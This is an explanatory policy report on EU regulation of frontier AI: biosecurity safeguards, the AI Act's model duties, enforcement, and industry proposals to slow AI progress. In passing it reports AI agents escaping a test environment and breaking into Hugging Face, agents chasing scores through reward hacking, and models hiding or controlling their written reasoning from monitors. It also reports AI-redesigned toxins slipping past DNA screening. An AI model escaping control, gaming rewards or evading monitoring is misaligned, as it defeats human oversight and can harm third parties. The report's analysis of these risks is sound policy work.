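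The delay is worth more if people use it to prepare. Suppose defenders need six months to halve an attacker's chance of success, whether or not the model is restricted. With open access, attackers have six months before the defences improve, and the year's total is 0.375. With the restriction, attackers get access only after the defences have improved, and the total is about 0.125. This works only if the people who have to prepare are among those approved for access.

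The open model also gives access to the 150,000 researchers who were shut out. Each has lost six months, for a total of 75,000 years of better research. If a successful attack would kill a million people, the restriction saves 250,000 lives on average, or more than three for each lost year of research, which few researchers could match. If a successful attack would instead cost a company €10 million, the restriction saves €2.5 million on average, or about €33 for each lost year, which is clearly too little to justify it.

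Cybercriminals are much more common than one person in a million, so the second calculation understates the case for restricting hacking tools. But the contrast between the two calculations still supports a short delay for most cyber capabilities and a longer one for the few biological capabilities that could start a pandemic.

Developers can delay public access to the newest abilities by restricting each new model at first, but this stops working once open models have the same ability. Blocking scientists after that mostly just sends them to the open model, which may have no filters and keeps no records for anyone to check.

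### Biological safeguards that don't depend on gating

Some safeguards still work after anyone can download a model's weights, such as keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, including researchers at Britain's AISI, tried this in 2025 with small language models. They removed texts about biological threats from the training data, and the models remained bad at the subject even after further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such material. The models' other abilities didn't suffer. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the question, so the method hinders a novice more than an expert with the right papers.

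Developers of specialised design tools can also leave dangerous genetic data out of training. The Arc Institute, which helped design working viruses that infect bacteria, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data for Evo 2, its open model of DNA, so the model was poor at predicting them. Other researchers later restored some of this ability by training the model on the missing data, which takes skill but doesn't require a frontier laboratory's budget.

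Leaving out the data also hinders people who design vaccines, because they need to understand those same viruses. As a compromise, developers could publish a tool without the most hazardous data and let vetted laboratories use a fuller version on a secure server. This brings back all the problems of vetting, but for far fewer people than use a general-purpose model.

The most promising control comes later, when someone tries to turn a design into a physical substance. Most laboratories order long stretches of DNA from a company, which can compare the sequence with known pathogens and toxins and check who the customer is. These checks work the same way whether the buyer used Mythos, an open model or a textbook, and they bother scientists only when an order looks suspicious, rather than every time they ask an AI model a question.

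Many companies that sell synthetic DNA already screen orders voluntarily, but the checks have had large gaps. In a 2023 experiment, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 companies sent them. A buyer can also divide an order between companies so that none sees the whole sequence.

AI creates another gap because it can redesign a toxin so that its sequence no longer resembles the original. Microsoft researchers led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz showed in 2025 that many such designs got past the screening software. They then worked with the software's makers on an update that caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. Attackers could still look for the remaining 3 percent, but they wouldn't know in advance which designs would both work and go undetected.

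The Commission's proposed Biotech Act would turn voluntary screening of DNA orders into a legal duty in the EU. Sellers of DNA that could help someone recreate a dangerous pathogen would have to check the order and whether the customer has a legitimate need for it. The proposal also covers benchtop machines that let laboratories print their own DNA, which would otherwise be an easy way around the checks. The act combines these controls with measures meant to speed up clinical trials.

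Screening DNA orders would not stop someone who took a pathogen from nature or stole it from a laboratory, and a buyer outside Europe could look for a seller in a country without a screening law. But in the invented example, a check that stopped nine out of ten otherwise successful attackers would cut the open model's risk from 0.5 attacks a year to 0.05. Europe would not need permission from an American company or government to require that check of everyone who sells DNA on its market.

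## What does the AI Act demand of the most capable models, and at what cost?

The EU can set conditions for selling a model in Europe, though it can't order a foreign company to supply one. Its AI Act, which became law in August 2024, has separate rules for uses of AI and for general-purpose models. The rules for uses depend on how much harm a use could do, so software that diagnoses patients faces far more of them than a spam filter. The rules for models apply whatever people do with the model, because a developer can't foresee every use of a system such as Claude. A company that builds a diagnostic tool on Claude must follow the rules for diagnostic tools, while Anthropic stays responsible for the model.

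### Which models pose a systemic risk?

The strictest model rules cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm that could arise from the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes this risk when a developer uses more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic, to train a model. A common approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

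A model with 100 billion parameters would cross the line after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but a developer can estimate it before training begins. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, even if training isn't finished. The developer can seek an exemption by arguing that the model is much weaker than the most advanced ones, but not by arguing that safeguards make a powerful model harmless. It must follow the rules while the Commission decides. The Commission can also apply the rules to a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the best.

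The threshold dates from 2023, and Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably cross it within months. Experts and national governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. A threshold that is too low burdens developers far behind the frontier and gives the Commission more models to supervise. Raising it would risk missing a small but very capable model, though the Commission could still designate such a model individually.

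Most specialised AI falls outside the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose only if it was trained with more than 10²³ operations and can produce language, images or video. A model that only predicts the weather or only reads mammograms doesn't qualify, however much compute was used to train it.

The same exemption can cover models that design viruses. Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, argues that large biological models could make an attack much deadlier, and wants the AI Office to state clearly that the Act covers them. She is right about the gap, but such a statement would not be enough to close it. Training Evo 2, an open DNA model, took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations, too few for the strictest rules to apply automatically. Even if it counted as a general-purpose model, the Commission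 would still have to designate it before those rules applied.

### What developers must do

The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out the duties for each group of models.

| Duty | All general-purpose models | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents for the authorities | Yes, with an exemption for open-source models | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes, with an exemption for open-source models | Yes |
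| Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | No | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its hardware from theft and attack | No | Yes |

The Act describes these duties only briefly, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission published it in July 2025. The safety chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. Under it, they are expected to examine whether a model could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks, manipulate people on a large scale or escape human control. They must send the AI Office a report on their tests and safeguards before release. If a model contributes to a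 serious disruption of critical infrastructure, they must report it within two days.

The Code's main weakness is that it leaves each developer to define how much risk it will accept. The AI Office can challenge a definition that is too lax, but the developer knows the model far better than the Office does.

Signing the Code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign still have to meet the legal duties, but they must find another way to show the Commission that they comply.

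### Powers, fines and staff

The duties began to apply in August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding documents, testing a model itself and ordering a developer to reduce a risk. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €40 billion in revenue, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. The 7 percent figure in ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) is the maximum for banned uses of AI, not for breaches of the model rules.

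The power to test models strengthens the Commission's position. In the spring, it could see Mythos only if Anthropic agreed. Virkkunen said that access would become mandatory where necessary, Agence Europe reported. The power is meant to let the AI Office check a model's risks and its developer's compliance, but it doesn't entitle European hospitals or banks to use the model to look for flaws in their own software.

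Agence Europe also reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The Next Web counted 36 people in the unit with the new powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain to have at least 160 staff supervising models by 2030. If models are improving as fast as METR estimates, 2030 would be late to reach that number.

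Enforcement could also cause political conflict with the United States. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a separate competition law, Donald Trump threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. A large fine for an American AI developer would probably provoke a similar reaction.

### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

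Most of the letters concerned training data and copyright, although press coverage linked them to that summer's hacking incidents. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the more than 30 companies that received these letters had not published proper summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Developers of some of the most advanced models received different questions, about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release.

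The Commission's own unit is small, but it also gets advice from the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The panel can formally alert the AI Office to a systemic risk. Its members include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Hjalmar Wijk, one of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack. On 9 October, the panel held a special meeting about models escaping control, models improving themselves, and whether people can still monitor them, according to the European Commission.

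In early November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe, Virkkunen told ECO and other journalists. Both companies had told the Commission about their July incidents before the public knew, and had filed reports. But Virkkunen said the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies don't always know what their own agents are doing.

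Virkkunen described requests for information as the usual first step, which an investigation could follow, though Punto Informatico calls this an investigation. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants stricter enforcement, told Soares in July that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Four months in, the Commission has asked useful questions but hasn't publicly penalised anyone under the model rules. That pace is reasonable for a legal case but slow for an incident that involved 700 agents, and companies might well conclude that a late or incomplete report has few consequences.

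### Does the Act cover models in testing?

The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. A Commission official told reporters that Brussels wouldn't apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. According to Punto Informatico, some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market.

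The official's argument looks weak. A developer places a model on the market by supplying it to someone in the course of business, and an agent that breaks into a server hasn't been supplied to anyone. The duty to test and reduce risks would also begin only after the harm was done, on the official's reading.

The Commission's own guidelines give it a better argument. They treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, and expect the developer to manage its risks from then on. Lexis+ also notes that the Commission regards some duties, such as notification, as applying during development. So if a model is sold in Europe, the Commission could ask whether the developer properly managed the risks of earlier tests. This would cover most frontier models, because most go on sale, but not one that escaped during a test and never reached the market. The guidelines also aren't binding,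 so the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide.

### Does it cover models used only inside a company?

The law is even less certain when a developer keeps its strongest model for internal use. Under the Commission's guidance, internal use counts as placing a model on the market if the model is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that writes much of the code for a product sold in Europe might qualify, but it is less clear whether a model that only helps design the next one would.

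*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) argues that the Act covers many models that companies use internally. To be useful inside a company, a model normally needs tools, computers and permission to act, and once it has these it is part of an AI system. The Act treats a developer's own model as placed on the market when the developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. If the Act covers internal systems, it therefore also covers the models inside them. Otherwise the Act could, strangely, apply to a company's weaker internal software but not to its most powerful models.

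But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The rules also apply only if there is some connection to Europe, such as staff there who use the system or its results. A company that kept both its best model and the model's work in California would have a strong case that the Act didn't apply.

The Act also exempts AI that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research, and a company might claim this exemption for a model that does AI research. Pistillo looks for the exemption's limit in EU chemicals law, which separates small experiments under controlled conditions from work on a product. By that standard, training a small model to deceive people in order to study deception would be science, while using a model to make the next commercial model more capable would be product development.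 Purpose is a better test than size, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and plainly science, but a research discovery can later become part of a product. Pistillo concludes that the question remains open.

The exemption lets a university train a model purely to study proteins without following the Act, but using a general-purpose model for science doesn't free that model's developer from its duties. The separate exemption for early testing doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, so a company can't avoid the rules by trying its software on patients and calling it development.

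The uncertainty about internal models matters more than the argument over testing, because companies can keep models internal for months. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the AI Office has set up a secure tool for whistleblowers. Employees may be the office's best source of information about models that no outsider has seen.

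### A hospital's diagnostic tool

Suppose a company in Leuven makes software that marks possible tumours on lung scans. Under the EU's medical-device law of 2017, software that informs a diagnosis usually needs approval from a notified body, an independent certifier that a national government has authorised. The company must provide clinical evidence, run a quality-management system and watch for problems after the sale. Approval can take more than a year.

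Because the device needs outside approval, the AI Act also classifies it as high-risk. The company will have to show that its training data suit the patients the tool is meant for, and that the software keeps records, resists hacking and lets a doctor overrule it. The company must also tell hospitals how accurate the tool is. The notified body can check these points together with the medical ones, so the company doesn't need two approvals. The hospital must follow the instructions, keep the software's records and have trained people oversee it.

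These requirements address real problems, such as doctors trusting a wrong suggestion and software working badly on a new group of patients. They can also apply to hospitals. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) explains that an organisation can take on a provider's duties if it repurposes a general system, such as Microsoft's Copilot, for a high-risk use. A radiology department that set up a chatbot to diagnose tumours could become legally responsible for a medical product.

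### What the Digital Omnibus changed

None of these high-risk rules apply yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that postponed them.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement of the model rules | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment and emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
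| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to the late arrival of both the technical standards for compliance and the national bodies that check companies, which made the burden "heavier than expected". The amendments also give some larger companies concessions that only small ones had before, and soften the duty to train staff in AI.

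Two other changes affect industry more directly. AI in a regulated product no longer counts as a safety component if it only improves convenience or efficiency, so a program that schedules a scanner's appointments should escape the high-risk rules. The lung-scan software will still be covered because it is itself the medical device. The Commission can also lift particular requirements where product law already gives the same protection.

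The EU has given hospitals and factories more time to comply but kept the timetable for frontier models, which fits von der Leyen's two aims rather well. The delay is less risky in medicine than in recruitment. A diagnostic tool still needs approval as a medical device during its delay, which lasts until 2028, but software that rejects job applicants faces no comparable check before December 2027.

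### What compliance costs

The best-known cost estimates are forecasts from before the Act became law. In 2021 the Commission expected the developer of an average high-risk system, costing €170,000, to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on checks. Together that is 5 to 9 percent of the system's cost. A supporting study by CEPS and two consultancies estimated that a new quality-management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up, which would be a serious burden for a start-up. The company in Leuven would already have such a system under medical-device law, so it would pay only to extend it.

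The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, used the same study to estimate a total cost of €31 billion over five years. CEPS researchers objected that this applied the costs of high-risk systems to all AI, when most AI isn't high-risk. Their objection was sound, but the lower figures are not very reliable either. Nobody has yet had to comply with the high-risk rules, and the EU now admits the burden was greater than it expected. The IMF's much larger estimate of lost productivity also covers other kinds of regulation, so it doesn't isolate the cost of the Act.

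Complying with the Act probably costs frontier developers such as OpenAI little compared with their revenue, but it can be a heavy burden for a smaller company trying to catch up. To illustrate with invented figures, if testing, security and reporting took 50 specialists at €300,000 each and €10 million of compute, the total would be €25 million a year. That is about 0.1 percent of revenue for a developer with €20 billion, and 12.5 percent for a European challenger with €200 million.

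### Has the Act delayed products?

Europeans have often had to wait for AI products, but usually because of laws other than the AI Act. Google's Bard chatbot arrived in the EU in July 2023, about four months after its American launch, after the Irish data protection authority raised questions. Meta postponed its AI assistant in 2024 after a request from the same authority. Apple held back its iPhone AI features in the EU until spring 2025 and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. All these delays came before the AI Act's rules for models applied.

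The clearest evidence since then suggests that the Act doesn't delay launches. Europeans could use Claude Fable 5 within three days of its launch in June 2026, ten months after the duties began. But this is only one launch, and developers may be more cautious now that the Commission can fine them. A company may also quietly decide never to offer a product in Europe, which is harder to detect than a late launch.

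### What companies complain about

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Philips and Mistral, asked the Commission to suspend important parts of the Act for two years. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules were holding Europe back. Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice that month, saying it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

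MedTech Europe, which represents makers of medical devices, objects mainly to two laws covering one product. It fears inconsistent requirements and longer queues at notified bodies that are already slow. The Commission partly agreed in December 2025, when it proposed making medical-device law the main route for AI in devices. This would be simpler for the company in Leuven, but it would be safe for patients only if the device rules included the AI Act's requirements on training data and human oversight.

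Much of this criticism is about how the Act works in practice. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), based on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil-society groups in fields including healthcare, found broad support for the Act's aims but concerns about implementation. The sample is too small to represent European industry, but late standards would hinder even a company that wanted to comply. The companies' strongest complaint was about the high-risk rules, and the Omnibus has largely resolved it for now.

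### Do the rules protect smaller firms?

The case for strict duties on a few large developers is that the companies building on their models can't test them properly themselves. If 10,000 European firms build products on one model and each spends €5,000 checking whether it could leak data or write malicious code, they spend €50 million in total. They would also do it badly, because they can't inspect the model or its training. The developer could test it far more thoroughly for less.

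The Act supports this division of labour. Developers must explain a model's abilities and limits to the firms that build on it, and those firms can complain to the AI Office if a developer doesn't. A firm that adapts a model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model, which very few will. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, criticised Europe's silence after the Hugging Face attack, so at least some small firms want the rules for large developers enforced.

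But the developer's tests won't show whether a model reads lung scans accurately, so the company in Leuven still has to prove that. The protection for small firms also depends on how well the AI Office enforces the rules, and its staff can't examine every model closely. Still, the argument for the model rules is stronger than the argument for making thousands of firms repeat the same checks, and anyone who wants to lighten the burden on European companies should start with the high-risk rules.

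### What the Act does about concentrated power

The Act does little to stop a few companies from holding the strongest AI. It does not limit a developer's compute or market share, and leaves both to competition law. The fixed costs of compliance could even help the leading companies slightly, although small developers avoid the most expensive duties until they train a very large model.

The AI Act helps reduce secrecy. A developer that plans to sell a model in Europe must tell the Commission about it during training, and officials can demand to test it. This gives Europe some warning of new abilities, but the warning is least certain for models that are never released outside the company. Those models would matter most if a small group wanted to use AI to gain power.

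The Act also cannot protect Europe from losing access to AI models. The Commission can order a dangerous model off the European market, but if Anthropic or the US government withdraws a safe one, the Act gives the Commission no power to require its return.

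## Should frontier AI be slowed while useful applications are promoted?

The AI Act makes developers manage the risks of their models, but it sets no limit on how capable a model may become. Many safety advocates want such a limit. They argue that society can have AI for medicine and industry without building superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially every mental task. In autumn 2026, the heads of some leading AI companies asked for the milder step of slowing frontier development.

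### Tool AI and the campaigns against superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable. More than 100,000 people have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning. The ban would not apply to useful AI tools, but the statement offers no way to recognise superintelligence before someone has built it.

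Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the institute, made a more exact distinction in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. He calls AI with only one or two of these "tool AI". AlphaFold, for example, is very good at its task but does nothing else and does not act on its own. A chatbot that answers a doctor's questions is general and fairly intelligent, but it acts only when instructed.

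Aguirre would allow such tools under rules that get stricter as a system combines more of the three properties, and would hold developers strictly liable for harm caused by systems with all three. He would also ban any model that takes more than 10²⁷ operations to train or runs at more than 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100 chips.

ControlAI, a London-based campaign group, focuses on persuading legislators. In its campaign statement, the group welcomes specialised AI for science and medicine, describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, and asks for binding rules on the most powerful systems. More than 100 British parliamentarians had backed the statement by December 2025. The group's longer plan, *A Narrow Path* (2024), is much stricter than the statement they signed.

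| Proposal | What it would prohibit | What it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Superintelligence, until there is scientific consensus and public support | Everything short of superintelligence |
| Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* | Models above the two compute limits | Tool AI, with stricter rules for riskier combinations |
| ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* | Superintelligence for 20 years, AI that improves AI, and AI that can break out of its environment | Specialised AI, and other powerful general models under licence |

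The Statement would not affect any product now on sale, because no current model beats people at everything. Aguirre's compute limit would probably not affect many either. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. That is less than a tenth of Aguirre's limit. Developers have learned to get more from the same compute, so a cap that looked strict in early 2025 would now allow most of these models.

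ControlAI's plan would apply at once and outlaw work under way today. A legislator could support the general aim of all three proposals without realising this. OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment in July, and AI already helps to improve AI. In August Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development and took some part in more than 90 percent of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026).

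### Can specialised and general AI still be separated?

Mammogram readers and AlphaFold fit well into the advocates' distinction between useful applications and frontier AI, but GPT-6 doesn't, because it designs proteins partly by directing specialised models. Aguirre's definition works better here than a simple division between narrow and general AI, because GPT-6 roughly counts as a tool while a scientist sets each task and checks the result. But the 10,000 OpenAI agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem were general, highly skilled and largely autonomous. Aguirre wants to restrict that combination, so his approach would also prevent some scientific advances.

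The loss would be smaller if governments stopped further progress but left existing models available. Laboratories would keep GPT-6 and Claude and lose only what stronger models would have added. A halt now would leave scientists with far better tools than a halt in 2023 would have, but today's hacking abilities would also remain.

Even then, frontier AI might keep improving. After a model has learned from text, developers train it further through reinforcement learning, rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. This can make the model more capable in general. Anthropic's capability score rose from 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 140 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, IT之家 reports, though the two were almost equally good at predicting text before reinforcement learning. A company that trained a frozen model to do chemistry or write hospital software might therefore also make it better at hacking.

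Restricting certain uses of the strongest models may work better than restricting general models themselves. A government could, for example, stop a developer from using its newest model to build the next one, but let doctors and engineers use the newest model freely. This would slow the process that worries safety advocates most. It would do nothing about misuse, which would still require filters and vetting.

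### The pacing proposals

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown, citing AI's growing role in building new AI and the attack on Hugging Face (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet by hijacking computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Developers would take enough time to make each model safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei set no numerical limit on the rate of progress.

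In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause on training the strongest models. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. He believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger, but that depends on how companies use the time. In one week of July, Anthropic spent only 6 percent of its research and development compute on safety, according to Infobae. If companies slowed down but kept the same division of effort, the danger would fall much less than Amodei hopes.

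On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable AI may become, in *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that even an AI that shared human values could escape human control if people could no longer follow what it was doing. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* explains that the limits would rise as safety methods and people's abilities improved. Before crossing a limit, a laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models did.

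*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a second essay published the same day, outlines a law requiring risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, and limits on the speed of self-improvement. In September, Amodei had relied heavily on voluntary action. According to Diario TI, public agencies or licensed testers could block a model's training or release. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor.

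That wait would slow companies little while people did most of the research, but much more if AI took over. Suppose a new model makes researchers 1.5 times as fast as the old one does. During a 90-day wait, they would do work that would have taken 60 days with the new model, so they would lose 30 days. If the new model made them ten times as fast, the same work would have taken nine days, and they would lose 81.

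*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, endorsed versions of Amodei's September plan within hours. Mark Zuckerberg disagreed. According to *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (The News International, 2026), he argued that each laboratory can set its own safe pace and has good reason to, because it could have to pay for any harm. But a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, so liability is weakest against the largest dangers.

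Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei points to some movement since then, citing a White House accord that recommends steps like embedded evaluators across the industry, and American plans for a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

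### How could anyone measure the limit?

OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Researchers calculate it after pretraining, the first stage of training. If the model gives the *i*-th piece of a text a probability of *pᵢ*, and there are *N* pieces:

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely words each time. Lower scores are better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to compute as a measure because much recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently. A limit on perplexity would cover that progress, unlike Aguirre's limit on compute.

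Perplexity is a flawed measure because it leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that perplexity has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. IT之家 reports his comparison of OpenAI's models, in which a higher capability score is better.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
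|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.9 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. It would also have encouraged companies to rely more on reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that badly designed rewards can teach agents to chase scores. OpenAI's agents were doing much the same when they attacked Hugging Face.

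Companies could also cheat on a perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter "Z", so it would predict ordinary text badly and look weaker than it was. They still think the limit would be better than nothing and could form part of a stricter system.

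Kaplan would combine measures such as capability tests after all training is finished, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up research. He would also place outside auditors inside companies and require a delay before a company uses a frontier model internally to build its successor. This combination is harder to game than a single number, but it leaves more room for argument about whether a company has crossed the threshold.

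Monitoring, the first test OpenAI proposed, is getting harder too. Developers often supervise a model by reading its written reasoning, but according to IT之家, Kaplan accepts that stronger models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.1 was also better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. Kaplan thinks separate monitoring models can still catch particular kinds of misconduct, such as tampering with a test, if developers improve the monitors along with the models.

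Perplexity therefore seems more useful as an alarm than as a limit. If it fell suddenly, inspectors could examine the model closely and base their decision on what it can do.

### Who would check, and would it be legal?

| Proposal | What triggers the slowdown | Measure | Who verifies | Antitrust problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September | Capabilities growing faster than safeguards | No fixed measure | Embedded evaluators | Needs government help for some agreements |
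| Altman and Brockman, November | A model reaching an agreed limit | Perplexity and other tests | Nobody named | Serious, because competitors would agree on limits |
| Amodei, November | A much more capable model, or failed safety tests | Tests set under a law | Public agencies or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | Small, if companies are obeying a law |
| Kaplan, December | Signs of uncontrolled self-improvement | Several measures together | Resident outside auditors | Depends on whether companies act alone or by agreement |

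Constantin (2026) explains in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that embedded evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops, and would be free to publish their findings. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that some authorities place inside banks. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to the idea, but Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither has given evaluators full employee access, partly to protect trade secrets.

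The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying one evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. It also links another, METR, to Anthropic through a funder whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. In METR's favour, it published its finding that Anthropic was speeding up while the company was preparing to sell shares and calling for a slowdown. But Accenture has a strong financial incentive not to offend its client. AI evaluators should work for a public authority, as bank supervisors do even where banks pay fees towards their own supervision.

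Without inspectors, outsiders have to take a slowdown on trust. Anthropic says it has moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, and that it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make future models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can check either claim, and that Anthropic exempts safety work from the 14-day wait but decides for itself what counts as safety work. Anthropic probably did postpone something, because it disclosed a delay to investors and lying to them would be risky.

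OpenAI says it suspended training and testing of its most capable models in September to work on safety. It also says that a laboratory that slows down alone can't know whether its rivals are doing the same. That is a good reason for an agreement to slow down together, but competition law makes one difficult. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that American courts could treat such an agreement as competitors conspiring to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection.

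The legally safest option is a law that applies to every developer, because companies can obey it without making an agreement with each other. Kaplan describes a second option, in which each company separately adopts the same limits. This is less risky than a contract, though a court might still infer a secret agreement if the companies' promises matched too closely.

The EU's treaties also ban agreements that limit technical development, with an exception for those that benefit consumers and preserve competition. The European Commission enforces that ban. If von der Leyen wants to help the laboratories control the pace of frontier AI development, the Commission could tell them which safety agreements it would accept.

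### How Europe responded

Many European companies thought the Americans were trying to protect their lead. Mistral accused some of them of "pushing for regulation designed to favour them over competitors" (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026, *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown*). Ben Brooks of Black Forest Labs, a German AI company, warned that arbitrary thresholds would discourage open development near the frontier. Roland Lescure, the French finance minister, said he could "clearly see their self-interest" in making everyone behind them slow down.

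Germany's digital ministry said that stopping AI development was unrealistic because Europe needed digital sovereignty. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reported that members of the European Parliament were divided over von der Leyen's hope of shaping the AI race, and that sceptics noted that most leading developers are outside Europe. On 1 December Politico reported that ministers were calling for a global AI safety pact. Such a pact could address the worry that whoever slows down first will lose, but only if the United States and China joined.

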